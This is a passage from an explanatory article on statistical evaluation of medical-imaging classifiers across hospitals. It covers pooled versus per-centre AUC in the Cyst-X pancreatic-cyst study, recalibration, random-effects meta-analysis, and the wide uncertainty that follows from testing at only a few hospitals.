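| Pooled AUC | 0.749 | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.775 |
| Mean over centres | 0.687 | 0.742 | 0.686 | 0.712 |

The apparent drop of 0.101 in AUC on T2 scans, mentioned earlier, comes from comparing a mean over folds with a mean over centres. When both designs use the mean over centres, the AUC rises by 0.026 instead. On T1 scans, the pooled AUC falls by 0.036 when centres are withheld, while the mean over centres rises by 0.055.

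The network is unlikely to really work better at unfamiliar centres. With random folds, five different models score each centre's patients, and differences in scale between those models can put patients from the same centre in the wrong order. When a centre is withheld, a single model scores all its patients, so this problem does not arise. The mean over folds has a different problem. Each random fold mixes patients from all seven centres, so a model can do better by recognising which centres have more high-risk patients.

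The proportion of high-risk patients differed greatly between those centres. On T2 scans, it was 9% at Northwestern University and 70% at Mayo Clinic Arizona. Scoring every patient by the rate of disease at their hospital, as Zech and colleagues tried on chest X-rays, would give a pooled AUC of 0.74 here, only slightly below the network's 0.775. The network could not have used exactly this rule at a withheld centre, because it had no way of knowing the rate there, but differences between centres may still have contributed to its pooled AUC. The researchers checked for this on the narrower task of telling high-risk from low-risk cysts. After they adjusted for the centre, each standard deviation increase in the score still went with about twice the odds of a high-risk cyst.

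That narrower task is more useful clinically, and it was harder. The mean AUC over random folds was 0.746 on T1 and 0.735 on T2. With centres withheld, the pooled AUC was 0.669 on T1 and 0.693 on T2, and the mean over centres was 0.641 and 0.670.

Both averages hide a lot of variation between hospitals. On the broader task, the T2 network's AUC at held-out hospitals ranged from 0.509 to 0.875. At Northwestern, its sensitivity was 12.5%, but its accuracy was 86% because few patients there were high-risk.

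### Why recalibration changes one summary and leaves the other alone

*Cyst-X* also simulated federated learning, in which hospitals keep their images and exchange only the network's internal numbers, or weights. In FedAvg, each hospital trains a copy of the network, and a central server averages the copies' weights and sends the result back for another round. FedProx adds a penalty, of strength *μ*, that grows as a hospital's copy moves away from the shared network.

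They then recalibrated every model. For each withheld centre, they took the model's predictions for its tuning patients, all from the training centres, and fitted a correction of the form

new logit = *a* + *b* × old logit

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. They applied the correction to the withheld centre's patients without using any of that centre's data to fit it. The results for T2 scans were:

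| Training method | Mean over centres | Pooled AUC before | Pooled AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images in one place | 0.712 | 0.775 | 0.756 |
| FedAvg | 0.723 | 0.652 | 0.721 |
| FedProx, *μ* = 0.1 | 0.686 | 0.742 | 0.754 |
| FedProx, *μ* = 0.3 | 0.710 | 0.624 | 0.782 |

FedProx with *μ* = 0.3 had a far lower pooled AUC than ordinary training before recalibration. The two performed almost equally well within centres, and recalibration removed the entire difference in pooled AUC.

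In the earlier example, suppose a recalibration multiplies the odds of every prediction at site 2 by four. The diseased patient's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the healthy patient's from 0.2 to 0.5. Their order doesn't change, so the site's AUC stays at 1.0. But across the two sites, both diseased patients, at 0.9 and 0.8, now score above both healthy ones, at 0.6 and 0.5, so the pooled AUC rises from 0.75 to 1.0.

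The same holds for any correction that preserves order, as this one does whenever *b* is positive. One model scores all the patients at a withheld centre, so one correction applies to all of them and cannot change that centre's AUC. It can, however, shift all of that centre's scores up or down relative to those of other centres. These shifts have a large effect because only about 16% of the pairs in the T2 data lie within a centre. The published AUCs and patient numbers imply that FedProx with *μ* = 0.3 ordered about 60% of the cross-centre pairs correctly before recalibration and about 78% after it.

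Recalibration does not always raise the pooled AUC. For the network trained on all images in one place, recalibration lowered the pooled AUC for T2 from 0.775 to 0.756 but raised it for T1 from 0.714 to 0.770.

### Distributional bias

Pooling has a further problem, even if every model is well calibrated to its own training data. Austin and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* for tests that withhold one patient at a time. Researchers have to pool the predictions from these tests because they can't calculate an AUC from a single patient.

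In a dataset of 10 diseased and 10 healthy patients, withholding a diseased patient leaves 9 of the 19 training patients with the disease (47%), while withholding a healthy patient leaves 10 of 19 (53%). A dummy model that ignores the patient and outputs the training prevalence therefore gives every diseased patient 0.47 and every healthy patient 0.53. Because every diseased patient scores lower than every healthy one, the pooled AUC is 0, although an uninformative model should get 0.5. A dummy model that gave higher scores when the training prevalence was lower would get an AUC of 1. The bias also affects real methods, and Austin and colleagues obtained AUCs consistently below 0.5 with random forests and nearest-neighbour models.

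Their demonstration concerns individual patients and small groups of patients, but the same arithmetic applies to whole sites if they differ in prevalence. At Mayo Clinic Florida, 48% of the *Cyst-X* patients with T2 scans were high-risk. Withholding that centre leaves training data with 17% high-risk patients, while withholding Northwestern leaves 29%. The dummy model would therefore give lower scores to the centre with the higher prevalence. Its pooled AUC would be 0.27 across all seven centres, and 0.45 in the stomach-tissue data, where the hospitals are more alike.

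Within a withheld site, the dummy classifier gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. Averaging the AUCs across sites therefore avoids this bias, as long as each site has its own model. The pooled AUC also avoids it if all the sites have the same prevalence.

The dummy classifier is an extreme case. The bias should be smaller for a classifier that separates patients well, because its scores differ far more between patients than the training prevalence differs between rounds. In *Cyst-X*, the pooled T2 AUC was above the mean over centres, so other effects must have outweighed any such bias. Recalibrating on tuning patients from the training centres does not remove the bias, because it ties each model's predictions to the prevalence at those centres. This may be one reason why recalibration lowered the pooled AUC of the network trained on all the images.

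### Random-effects meta-analysis, step by step

A plain average of site AUCs gives a hospital with 18 patients as much weight as one with 187. Weighting by number of patients gives large hospitals too much weight if hospitals really differ, because extra patients from one hospital add little information about the others. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, expect such differences, partly because patients at the same hospital receive similar care.

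Random-effects meta-analysis is a compromise between the two kinds of weighting, and it also estimates how much hospitals differ. The steps below follow *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* (Allotey, Snell and colleagues, 2017), a plan for testing models that predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, across many studies. They also work with withheld hospitals in place of studies.

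1. Convert each site's AUC to the logit scale: *yₖ* = ln[AUC*ₖ* / (1 − AUC*ₖ*)]. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so its sampling errors are lopsided near the top of the scale. On the logit scale they are closer to a normal distribution.

2. Convert its standard error, which measures sampling error within the site: *sₖ* = SE(AUC*ₖ*) / [AUC*ₖ* × (1 − AUC*ₖ*)].

3. Assume that each site has its own true value, *μₖ*, and that these true values vary around an overall mean: *yₖ* ~ Normal(*μₖ*, *sₖ*²) and *μₖ* ~ Normal(*μ*, τ²). The between-site variance, τ², measures how much true performance differs between sites. Software usually estimates it by restricted maximum likelihood, which looks for the τ² that best explains the spread of results beyond what sampling error would produce.

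4. Weight each site by *wₖ* = 1 / (*sₖ*² + τ²) and take the weighted mean, *μ̂* = Σ*wₖyₖ* / Σ*wₖ*. If τ² is zero, large sites dominate. If τ² is large, the weights are nearly equal.

5. Calculate *I*², the share of the total variability that comes from real differences between sites: *I*² = τ² / (τ² + *s*²), where *s*² is a typical within-site variance.

6. Calculate a confidence interval for the mean by the Hartung-Knapp method: *μ̂* ± *t* × SE(*μ̂*), where SE(*μ̂*)² = Σ*wₖ*(*yₖ* − *μ̂*)² / [(*K* − 1)Σ*wₖ*]. The multiplier *t* comes from the *t* distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom, for *K* sites, which widens the interval to allow for uncertainty about the variances.

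7. Calculate a prediction interval for one new site: *μ̂* ± *t* × √(τ² + SE(*μ̂*)²), this time with *K* − 2 degrees of freedom.

8. Convert the results back to AUCs with 1 / (1 + e^(−*y*)).

*Cyst-X* has the numbers needed to work through this, since its researchers give an AUC and a 95% interval for every withheld centre. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives an approximate standard error. For the T2 network trained on all the images in one place, the calculation starts as follows:

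| Withheld centre | High-risk / other patients | AUC | *yₖ* | *sₖ* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 24 / 127 | 0.834 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 17.5% |
| Mayo Clinic Florida | 63 / 67 | 0.808 | 1.44 | 0.24 | 19.2% |
| Northwestern | 16 / 171 | 0.596 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 17.6% |
| Allegheny | 4 / 14 | 0.875 | 1.95 | 0.87 | 5.6% |
| Mayo Clinic Arizona | 16 / 7 | 0.509 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 9.9% |
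| Istanbul | 14 / 49 | 0.719 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 13.7% |
| Erasmus | 15 / 68 | 0.642 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 16.5% |

The estimate of τ² is about 0.23, and *I*² is about 66%, so roughly two thirds of the variation reflects real differences between centres. If τ² were set to zero, Mayo Clinic Florida would receive 29% of the weight and Allegheny 2%.

The mean on the logit scale is 0.96, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.72. The confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.82 and the prediction interval from 0.40 to 0.91. The confidence interval concerns average performance across centres like these. A hospital considering the network needs the prediction interval, which is so wide that the network might rank its patients very well or no better than chance.

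More patients at the same seven centres would reduce the *sₖ* values but not the real differences between centres. More centres would narrow the confidence interval towards a single value. The prediction interval would also narrow, but if the true τ² is 0.23 and the mean stays the same, it would not become much narrower than 0.50 to 0.87.

The calculation assumes that the seven results are independent, although the models share most of their training data. It also assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution, and seven centres are too few to check this.

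Kokkinakis, Kritsotakis and colleagues (2023), in *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications*, used this approach for a model based on clinical records from emergency abdominal surgery. To keep the estimates stable, they used only the seven of their 11 centres in Greece and Cyprus that had at least 50 patients. They calculated prediction intervals for a new centre. Leaving out small centres avoids very noisy results like Allegheny's, but the interval then describes larger new centres, and small hospitals may differ from these in ways other than size.

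The method also works for calibration. Allotey and colleagues combine the calibration slope and the average gap between predicted and observed risk without converting them to another scale. They also suggest estimating how likely a model is to perform well in a new setting, for example with an AUC of at least 0.7 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. Based on the figures above, the T2 network has a little under a 60% chance of reaching an AUC of 0.7 at a new centre, before any requirement on calibration is added.

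## What can be concluded from only a few hospitals?

A leave-one-site-out test uses the hospitals in the dataset to represent all the hospitals where someone might use the classifier. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) describes this as replacing the unknown distribution of groups with the distribution of the observed ones. With three hospitals, the test gives only three results to generalise from, however many patients each hospital has. The sample size for a claim about new hospitals is therefore the number of hospitals in the dataset.

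### Three centres and 600 cases

Baygin and colleagues constructed an example that makes the difference easy to calculate. Three centres supply 200 examinations each, half of them from diseased patients, and each centre's device shifts some of the image features. Random cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93%. Withholding each centre in turn gives lower and very unequal results:

| Withheld centre | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval for that centre |
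|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 of 200 | 89% | 84% to 93% |
| 2 | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 3 | 122 of 200 | 61% | 54% to 67% |

Overall, 460 of the 600 diagnoses are correct, or 76.7%. Treating the 600 cases as independent gives a standard error of √(0.767 × 0.233 / 600), or 1.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 80%. This interval is a reasonable estimate of accuracy for more patients from the same three centres, but not for patients from a fourth. The results for centres 1 and 3 already lie far outside it.

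If each centre counts as one observation, the sample size is three, with a mean accuracy of 76.7% and a standard deviation of 14.3 points. The standard error of the mean is 14.3/√3, or 8.3 points. With only three observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval for average accuracy is 77% ± 36 points. The prediction interval for one new centre is 77% ± 71 points, or 6% to 148%. The upper limit is impossible, and arises because the method assumes a normal distribution, which is unbounded. Calculating the interval on the logit scale keeps it below 100%, but it still covers almost every possible accuracy, from 6% to over 99%.

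The classifier's correctness on two cases from the same centre has a correlation of about 0.11. With 200 cases per centre, the effective sample size is therefore 27, meaning that the 600 cases give as much information about average accuracy across centres as 27 independent cases would.

### How the uncertainty falls with more hospitals

A simple prediction interval for the result at one new hospital is the mean plus or minus

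*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*K*)

Here *K* is the number of hospitals, *s* is the standard deviation of their results, and *t* comes from the *t* distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. The table uses *s* = 0.05, which would be a fairly modest spread for an AUC.

| Hospitals | *t* | Half-width for the next hospital | Half-width for the average | Plausible range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
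| 3 | 4.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

If the AUC averages 0.85 across the tested hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% prediction interval for a new hospital would run from 0.60 up to the maximum of 1 with three hospitals tested, and from 0.74 to 0.96 with 20. Testing more hospitals would hardly narrow it further, because if the true standard deviation between hospitals is 0.05, the interval's half-width cannot fall below 1.96 × 0.05, or about 0.10.

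These figures depend on the assumptions that the hospitals' results are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that the new hospital comes from the same population and tests about as many patients as the others. The number of patients matters because *s* includes sampling error within hospitals. The random-effects method in the previous section separates that error from the real differences between hospitals.

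The interval for three hospitals is so wide mainly because three results give a poor estimate of how much hospitals vary, as the last column shows. Close agreement between three hospitals is therefore weak evidence that a classifier works equally well everywhere. If the true standard deviation between hospitals is 0.05, about one in seven studies of three hospitals will still find a standard deviation below 0.02.

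### A counting argument

We can make a weaker statement without assuming a normal distribution. If the hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them was equally likely beforehand, then a new hospital is as likely to be the worst as any of the *K* already observed. Ignoring ties, it therefore does worse than all of them with probability 1/(*K* + 1). This probability is 25% after three hospitals, 17% after five, 9% after ten and 5% after 19.

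The new hospital is as likely to be the best as the worst. The chance that it falls outside the observed range is therefore 2/(*K* + 1), or one half after three hospitals. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting the observed range, here 61% to 89%, because a *t* interval from three hospitals is unstable and can exceed 100%. The range is a sensible description of the results, but a fourth hospital is as likely to fall outside it as inside.

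Conformal prediction, a method that provides guarantees for individual predictions, uses the same counting. You, Ou and colleagues (2026) apply it to patients in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. To find a limit that a new score will exceed with probability at most *α*, they sort *n* earlier scores and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. If that position is greater than *n*, the limit is infinite. If we apply this rule to hospitals' error rates with *α* = 5%, the limit is infinite when there are fewer than 19 hospitals.

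This argument cannot be used to estimate how much worse the next hospital might be. The 25% is an average over all the sets of three hospitals that a study might have recruited, and the chance is higher if the set happened to contain only easy ones. The figure is exact only when one fixed model is tested at outside hospitals. In a leave-one-site-out test it is an approximation, because the final model has trained on one more hospital than the models that produced the scores.

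Having only a few hospitals also limits comparisons between two classifiers. In the reference run of the stomach-tissue study, the new model beat attention pooling at all five hospitals. If neither model were better, each would win at a given hospital with probability one half, so the same model would win at all five with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. A test that uses only the direction of each difference therefore could not have reached the conventional 5% level with five hospitals. It needs at least six.

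### Why the results depend on one another

The calculations so far treat the hospitals' results as independent, which is not quite true. Each hospital's data are used for testing in one round and for training in all the others, so an unusual hospital affects all the scores.

In the model that predicts a liver's brightness from the average of its training scans, one unusual hospital can raise the error at every hospital. Suppose three hospitals have average brightnesses of 0, 0 and 3. When the third is withheld, the model predicts 0 and the squared error is 9. When either of the others is withheld, the model predicts 1.5 and the squared error is 2.25. If the third hospital's average were also 0, all three errors would be 0. For this model, if hospital averages follow a normal distribution and scans are plentiful, the true variance of the average error across *K* hospitals is *K*/(*K* − 1)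 times the variance calculated by treating the results as independent. It is 50% larger with three hospitals and 11% larger with ten.

### Why no estimator of the variance is unbiased

Geras and Sutton give a general formula. Let *K* hospitals supply *M* patients each, and let a patient's error be 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a correct one. The variance of the average error, *θ*, then has three parts:

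*θ* = (1/(*K*²*M*)) Σ*ₖ* *σₖ*² + ((*M* − 1)/(*K*²*M*)) Σ*ₖ* *ωₖ* + (1/*K*²) Σ*ₖ*≠*ₗ* *γₖₗ*

Here *σₖ*² is the variance of one patient's error at hospital *k*, *ωₖ* is the covariance between the errors of two patients at that hospital, and *γₖₗ* is the covariance between the errors of patients at two different hospitals. Each hospital has its own values because the formula takes the hospitals as given. If they are instead random draws from a population, every hospital has the same expected values beforehand, and the formula becomes

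*θ* = *σ*²/(*KM*) + (*M* − 1)*ω*/(*KM*) + (*K* − 1)*γ*/*K*

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2003) uses a decomposition of the same form for random folds. When the folds are withheld hospitals, *ω* includes the real differences between hospitals, because the classifier's errors tend to cluster at difficult ones. Adding patients shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second at about *ω*/*K*, which only more hospitals can reduce. In the three-centre example, if we ignore *γ*, ten times as many patients at each centre would lower the standard error only from 8.3 points to 8.1.

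To estimate *θ*, researchers have only the errors from one dataset. Three averages are available, with these expected values, where *μ* is the true average error:

| Average of | Expected value | Weight needed to obtain *θ* |
|---|---|---|
| each patient's squared error | *σ*² + *μ*² | 1/(*KM*) |
| products of two errors at the same hospital | *ω* + *μ*² | (*M* − 1)/(*KM*) |
| products of two errors at different hospitals | *γ* + *μ*² | (*K* − 1)/*K* |

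The three weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum has an expected value of *θ* + *μ*². Cancelling *μ*² would require weights that add up to 0, and weights cannot add up to both 0 and 1. Subtracting the square of the observed average error does not help either, because its expected value is also *θ* + *μ*² and the difference would average 0. If scores are low at all the hospitals, we cannot tell from one dataset whether the task is hard everywhere or whether the shared training data happened to lower all the scores.

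The usual variance estimate, *s*²/*K*, is too small by *γ* on average. Bengio and Grandvalet warn that naive estimators can grossly underestimate the variance. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that, with random folds, nominal 95% intervals calculated from the spread between five folds contained the true value only about 55% of the time across 1,833 datasets. The best alternative tested reached about 87%.

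The theorem rules out only an estimator that is unbiased for every possible distribution. Geras and Sutton propose two biased estimators, and one had negligible bias on the Amazon reviews when each product category had many reviews. But both treat the sources as fixed and shrink towards zero as the number of cases per source grows. They measure how much the result would change with new patients at the same hospitals, so they are of little use for a claim about new hospitals.

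### Why more seeds and repeats do not help

Researchers often train each network several times with different random seeds, which change its starting weights and the order of the training images. Five hospitals and 20 seeds give 100 scores, but dividing their standard deviation by √100 would count the 20 tests at each hospital as tests at 20 different hospitals.

Suppose scores vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05, and seeds add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.02. With five hospitals and one seed each, the standard error of the average score is 0.024. Unlimited seeds would reduce it to 0.022, and so would a sixth hospital with a single seed. A few seeds are still worth running because they show whether training is unstable.

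Repeating random splits has a similar limit. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, two algorithms differ by 0.025 on average over 50 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.040. A standard *t* test gives *P* = 0.000055. Correcting for the overlap between training sets, which adds a term to the variance based on the ratio of test cases to training cases, gives *P* = 0.091. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, unlimited repeats would lower the corrected *P* only to about 0.06.

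Repeated random splits do not give independent results, even when all of a hospital's data stay in the same group. You et al. divided 82 hospitals into groups for training, calibration and testing in ten different ways, and they point out that the ten results are not independent replications because they share hospitals.

### Resampling whole hospitals

The bootstrap can account for the grouping of patients by resampling whole hospitals instead of patients. With the three centres, each resample draws three times from the list of 89%, 80% and 61% and takes the average. Of the 27 equally likely sequences, one draws centre 3 all three times. Since 1/27 is 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, the interval is 61% to 89%, the same as the observed range. No resample can contain a hospital worse than the worst one in the data. The bootstrap standard error is also too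 small. With *K* hospitals it is √((*K* − 1)/*K*) times the correct value, which makes it 18% too small for three hospitals.

Simulations suggest that the bootstrap needs dozens of groups. In *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Second-Order Remainders* (2026), intervals from two versions of the bootstrap contained the true value 86% to 87% of the time with ten groups, about 93% with 30 and 94% with 50. Coverage for the jackknife, which leaves out one group at a time and measures how much the estimate changes, stayed close to 95% throughout. For a plain average over hospitals, the jackknife standard error is *s*/√*K*. According to *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018), researchers commonly regard 30 to 50 groups as necessary for reliable intervals, which is consistent with the bootstrap figures.

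*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (Anglin, 2026) reports the simulation closest to a classifier test. The groups are people who each wrote about 30 texts, the true performance is 90%, and the correlation within a person is about 0.1, much as in the three-centre example. Intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true performance about 65% of the time. When whole people were resampled, this coverage was below 90% with fewer than 20 people and stayed below 95% even with 50.

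A different method did much better, with coverage near 95% for five or more people. It calculates the effective sample size and multiplies it by (1.96/*t*)² to allow for the small number of groups. It then uses the result in the Wilson formula, a standard interval for proportions that stays between 0% and 100%. For the three centres, the effective sample size of the 600 cases is 27, and the multiplication reduces it to fewer than six. The method works for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity but not directly for an AUC. Anglin did not test it with as few as three groups.

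Anglin also compares ways of dividing a fixed number of labelled texts among people. With 400 texts, taking ten from each of 40 people gives an interval of ±0.043, while taking 50 from each of eight people gives ±0.093. By the same reasoning, a team that can label only 400 scans learns more about average performance by taking them from 40 hospitals than from eight.

### Hartung-Knapp and prediction intervals

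Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, tested the Hartung-Knapp interval from the previous section in simulations with 2 to 11 studies. Coverage was close to 95% when studies were equal in size, even with very few studies. It fell when sizes differed by a factor of ten, especially with few studies. Imaging datasets are often that uneven. In the stomach-tissue dataset, the hospital with the most slides has 13 times as many as the one with the fewest.

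The interval's width depends on how far the hospitals' results lie from their weighted mean, so it can become arbitrarily narrow if the results happen to agree closely. A modified version keeps the standard error from falling below 1/√Σ*wₖ*, the value implied by the weights alone. Röver and colleagues recommend this version for few studies of unequal size, although its intervals tend to be too wide, extremely so with two studies.

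In a meta-analysis of three genetic studies of childhood arthritis, the estimated between-study variance, τ², was zero, but its confidence interval was also compatible with real differences between the studies that would account for 90% of the variation (*I*² = 0.90). The standard confidence interval for the association ruled out no association, but the modified interval did not.

Prediction intervals need more hospitals than intervals for the average, because they depend directly on τ². Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, simulated meta-analyses of 4 to 20 studies. The usual formulas treat an estimate of τ² as if it were the true value, and their coverage was well below 95% with few studies, particularly with five. The interval of 0.40 to 0.91 calculated earlier for the pancreatic-cyst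 network came from such a formula and seven centres, so it may well be too narrow.

*Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa, 2018) proposes an alternative whose coverage was generally close to 95%. It draws many values of τ² that are compatible with the observed spread, instead of relying on one. Noma and Schwarzer extend the idea by drawing a value of τ², then an average, then a value for a new site. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the new-site values. Coverage was the same as or slightly higher than with the earlier method, and the intervals were somewhat wider.

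### Stating a prior for the variation

A Bayesian analysis adds outside information about τ through a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value is before seeing the data. In *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) recommend a half-normal prior, which favours small values and makes very large ones unlikely. In their simulations with 3, 5 and 10 studies, this prior gave intervals for the average with coverage above 95% in a range of settings. These intervals tended to be shorter than Hartung-Knapp intervals.

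The drawback is that the prior strongly influences the result when studies are few. The recommended scales of 0.5 and 1.0 are for treatment effects measured as log odds ratios, and they may not suit classifiers. Translating τ into AUCs helps in judging whether a prior is reasonable. The table does this on the logit scale, assuming a typical AUC of 0.80.

| τ | Range containing 95% of hospitals' true AUCs |
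|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 to 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.36 to 0.97 |

A half-normal prior with scale 0.5 puts half its probability on values of τ below 0.34, and one with scale 1.0 puts half below 0.67. The estimate of τ for the pancreatic-cyst network was about 0.48. Estimates from similar classifiers tested at many hospitals would be a better basis for a prior than a general convention, and Friede and colleagues also prefer specific information where it is reliable.

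Applied to the three centres, the methods give very different 95% intervals for accuracy:

| Method | Average centre | Next centre |
|---|---|---|
| 600 independent cases | 73% to 80% | – |
| Resampling whole centres | 61% to 89% | – |
| Wilson interval with both adjustments | 37% to 95% | – |
| Hartung-Knapp | 32% to 97% | 0% to 100% |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 0.5 | about 60% to 90% | about 39% to 95% |
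| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 1.0 | about 51% to 93% | about 23% to 98% |

Doubling the scale of the prior lowers the bottom of the forecast range for the next centre from about 39% to 23%. Three centres are too few to show which figure is more accurate. Researchers who use this method should therefore choose the prior before seeing the results, report it, and show how the forecast changes under at least one other prior.

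### Showing every hospital

With three to five hospitals, a list of the results is often more useful than any interval. Baygin and colleagues advise reporting the result from every hospital and treating the conclusions as exploratory when there are very few hospitals. A reader who sees results of 89%, 80% and 61%, along with the device and patients at each hospital, can look for the one most like their own.

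Data from a few hospitals can also answer some questions. Centre 3's confidence interval lies well below those of the other two, so the classifier clearly does not work equally well at all three centres, and the 93% from random cross-validation is too high for centres 2 and 3. One bad result disproves a claim that a classifier works everywhere. Even after three good results, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the next hospital does worse than any of them. Finding out why centre 3 did badly is harder, because its device, protocol, patients and labels may all differ from those of the other two.

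## What goes wrong when hospitals contribute few or uneven cases?

A withheld hospital's score depends partly on which of its patients happen to be in the dataset. If there are only a few, another sample from the same hospital could give a very different AUC, even though neither the classifier nor the hospital has changed. Hanley and McNeil (1982) derived a formula for the standard error of an AUC that needs only the AUC and the number of patients in each class:

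SE(AUC)² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*P* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*N* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] ÷ (*P* × *N*)

Here *A* is the AUC, *P* the number of diseased patients and *N* the number of healthy ones. *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the probability that two random diseased patients both score higher than a random healthy one. *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates the probability that one random diseased patient scores higher than two random healthy ones.

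For example, a classifier might have an AUC of 0.85 at a hospital with 10 diseased and 40 healthy patients. Then *Q*₁ is 0.739, *Q*₂ is 0.781, and the expression in square brackets is 2.56. Dividing by the 400 pairs gives a variance of 0.0064, so the standard error is 0.08. The table compares this with the standard errors at other hospitals that have the same AUC. The confidence intervals are calculated on the logit scale.

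| Diseased | Healthy | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.080 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.077 | 0.63 to 0.95 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.056 | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.79 to 0.89 |

Having ten times as many healthy patients hardly makes the first result more precise, because the hospital still has only 10 diseased patients. The AUC is calculated from pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, and each diseased patient is in a tenth of them, so a single diseased patient whose score dropped from the highest to the lowest would lower the AUC by 0.10. A hospital's total number of patients can therefore be a poor guide to how precise its AUC is.

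Differences in measured AUC between small hospitals can easily be due to chance. Suppose the true AUC is 0.85 at two hospitals, each with 10 diseased and 40 healthy patients. The standard error of the difference between their measured AUCs is √2 × 0.08, or 0.11, so the measured AUCs will differ by more than 0.10 in about 38% of studies. With 100 diseased and 400 healthy patients at each hospital, this would happen in about 0.5% of studies. Among five hospitals of the smaller size, the best and worst measured AUCs would differ by about 0.19 on average, even if the classifier works equally well at all five.

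The formula seems to be a good approximation. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it with DeLong's method, which uses every individual score, on 40 sets of molecules. The two methods agreed closely, with the largest differences on two sets that had only 8 and 16 positive cases. Dependence between cases is a bigger problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* (2026) warns that the formula can understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions.

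### How many patients a reliable interval needs

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested how confidence intervals behave on realistic medical data. They used 12 classification tasks and 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines a structure such as a tumour. They had 19 trained models for each kind of task, giving 456 combinations of model and task.

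For each combination, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's real results and treated it as the truth. They then sampled up to 10,000 artificial test sets of a given size from it, calculated a confidence interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true performance. A good 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time and be as narrow as possible.

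The number of patients needed varied from a few dozen to several thousand. An interval 0.1 wide (about ±0.05) typically required 50 patients for segmentation and 250 for classification. Halving the width required about 250 patients for the usual segmentation measure, about 1,000 for balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class), and more than 1,000 for the AUC. André and colleagues suggest that classification needs more patients because each one contributes only a right or wrong answer, whereas a segmented image contributes information from every pixel.

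These figures assume independent patients from one population, so in a leave-one-site-out test they apply to each hospital separately. None of the seven centres in the pancreatic-cyst study had 250 patients with T2 scans.

The choice of measure also affects whether an interval is reliable. For accuracy, about 50 patients were enough for coverage of roughly 94%, but balanced accuracy needed three times as many. Balanced accuracy gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, so a few patients can change the result a lot. Class imbalance also explained most of the worst failures. With 50 patients and a standard bootstrap, every severe failure for accuracy involved an imbalanced dataset, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy.

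No method of calculating the interval was best in every setting:

| Method | What André and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap, the middle 95% of resampled results | the most dependable across settings |
| Basic bootstrap, which reflects that range around the observed result | almost always the worst coverage of the bootstrap methods |
| BCa bootstrap, which corrects for bias and skew | often very good, but failed badly for medians |
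| Wilson interval, for accuracy only | best with fewer than about 25 patients |
| Hoeffding's inequality, which makes almost no assumptions | typically over three times wider than the percentile bootstrap |

With 10 patients, the Wilson interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap. But classification intervals at that size were typically about 0.5 wide, so even a method that captures the uncertainty more accurately can't give a precise estimate from 10 patients.

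### Small gains between models

Comparing two models on a small test set is just as hard. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 classification and segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. Among the classification papers, the median gain in accuracy over the second-best method was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images.

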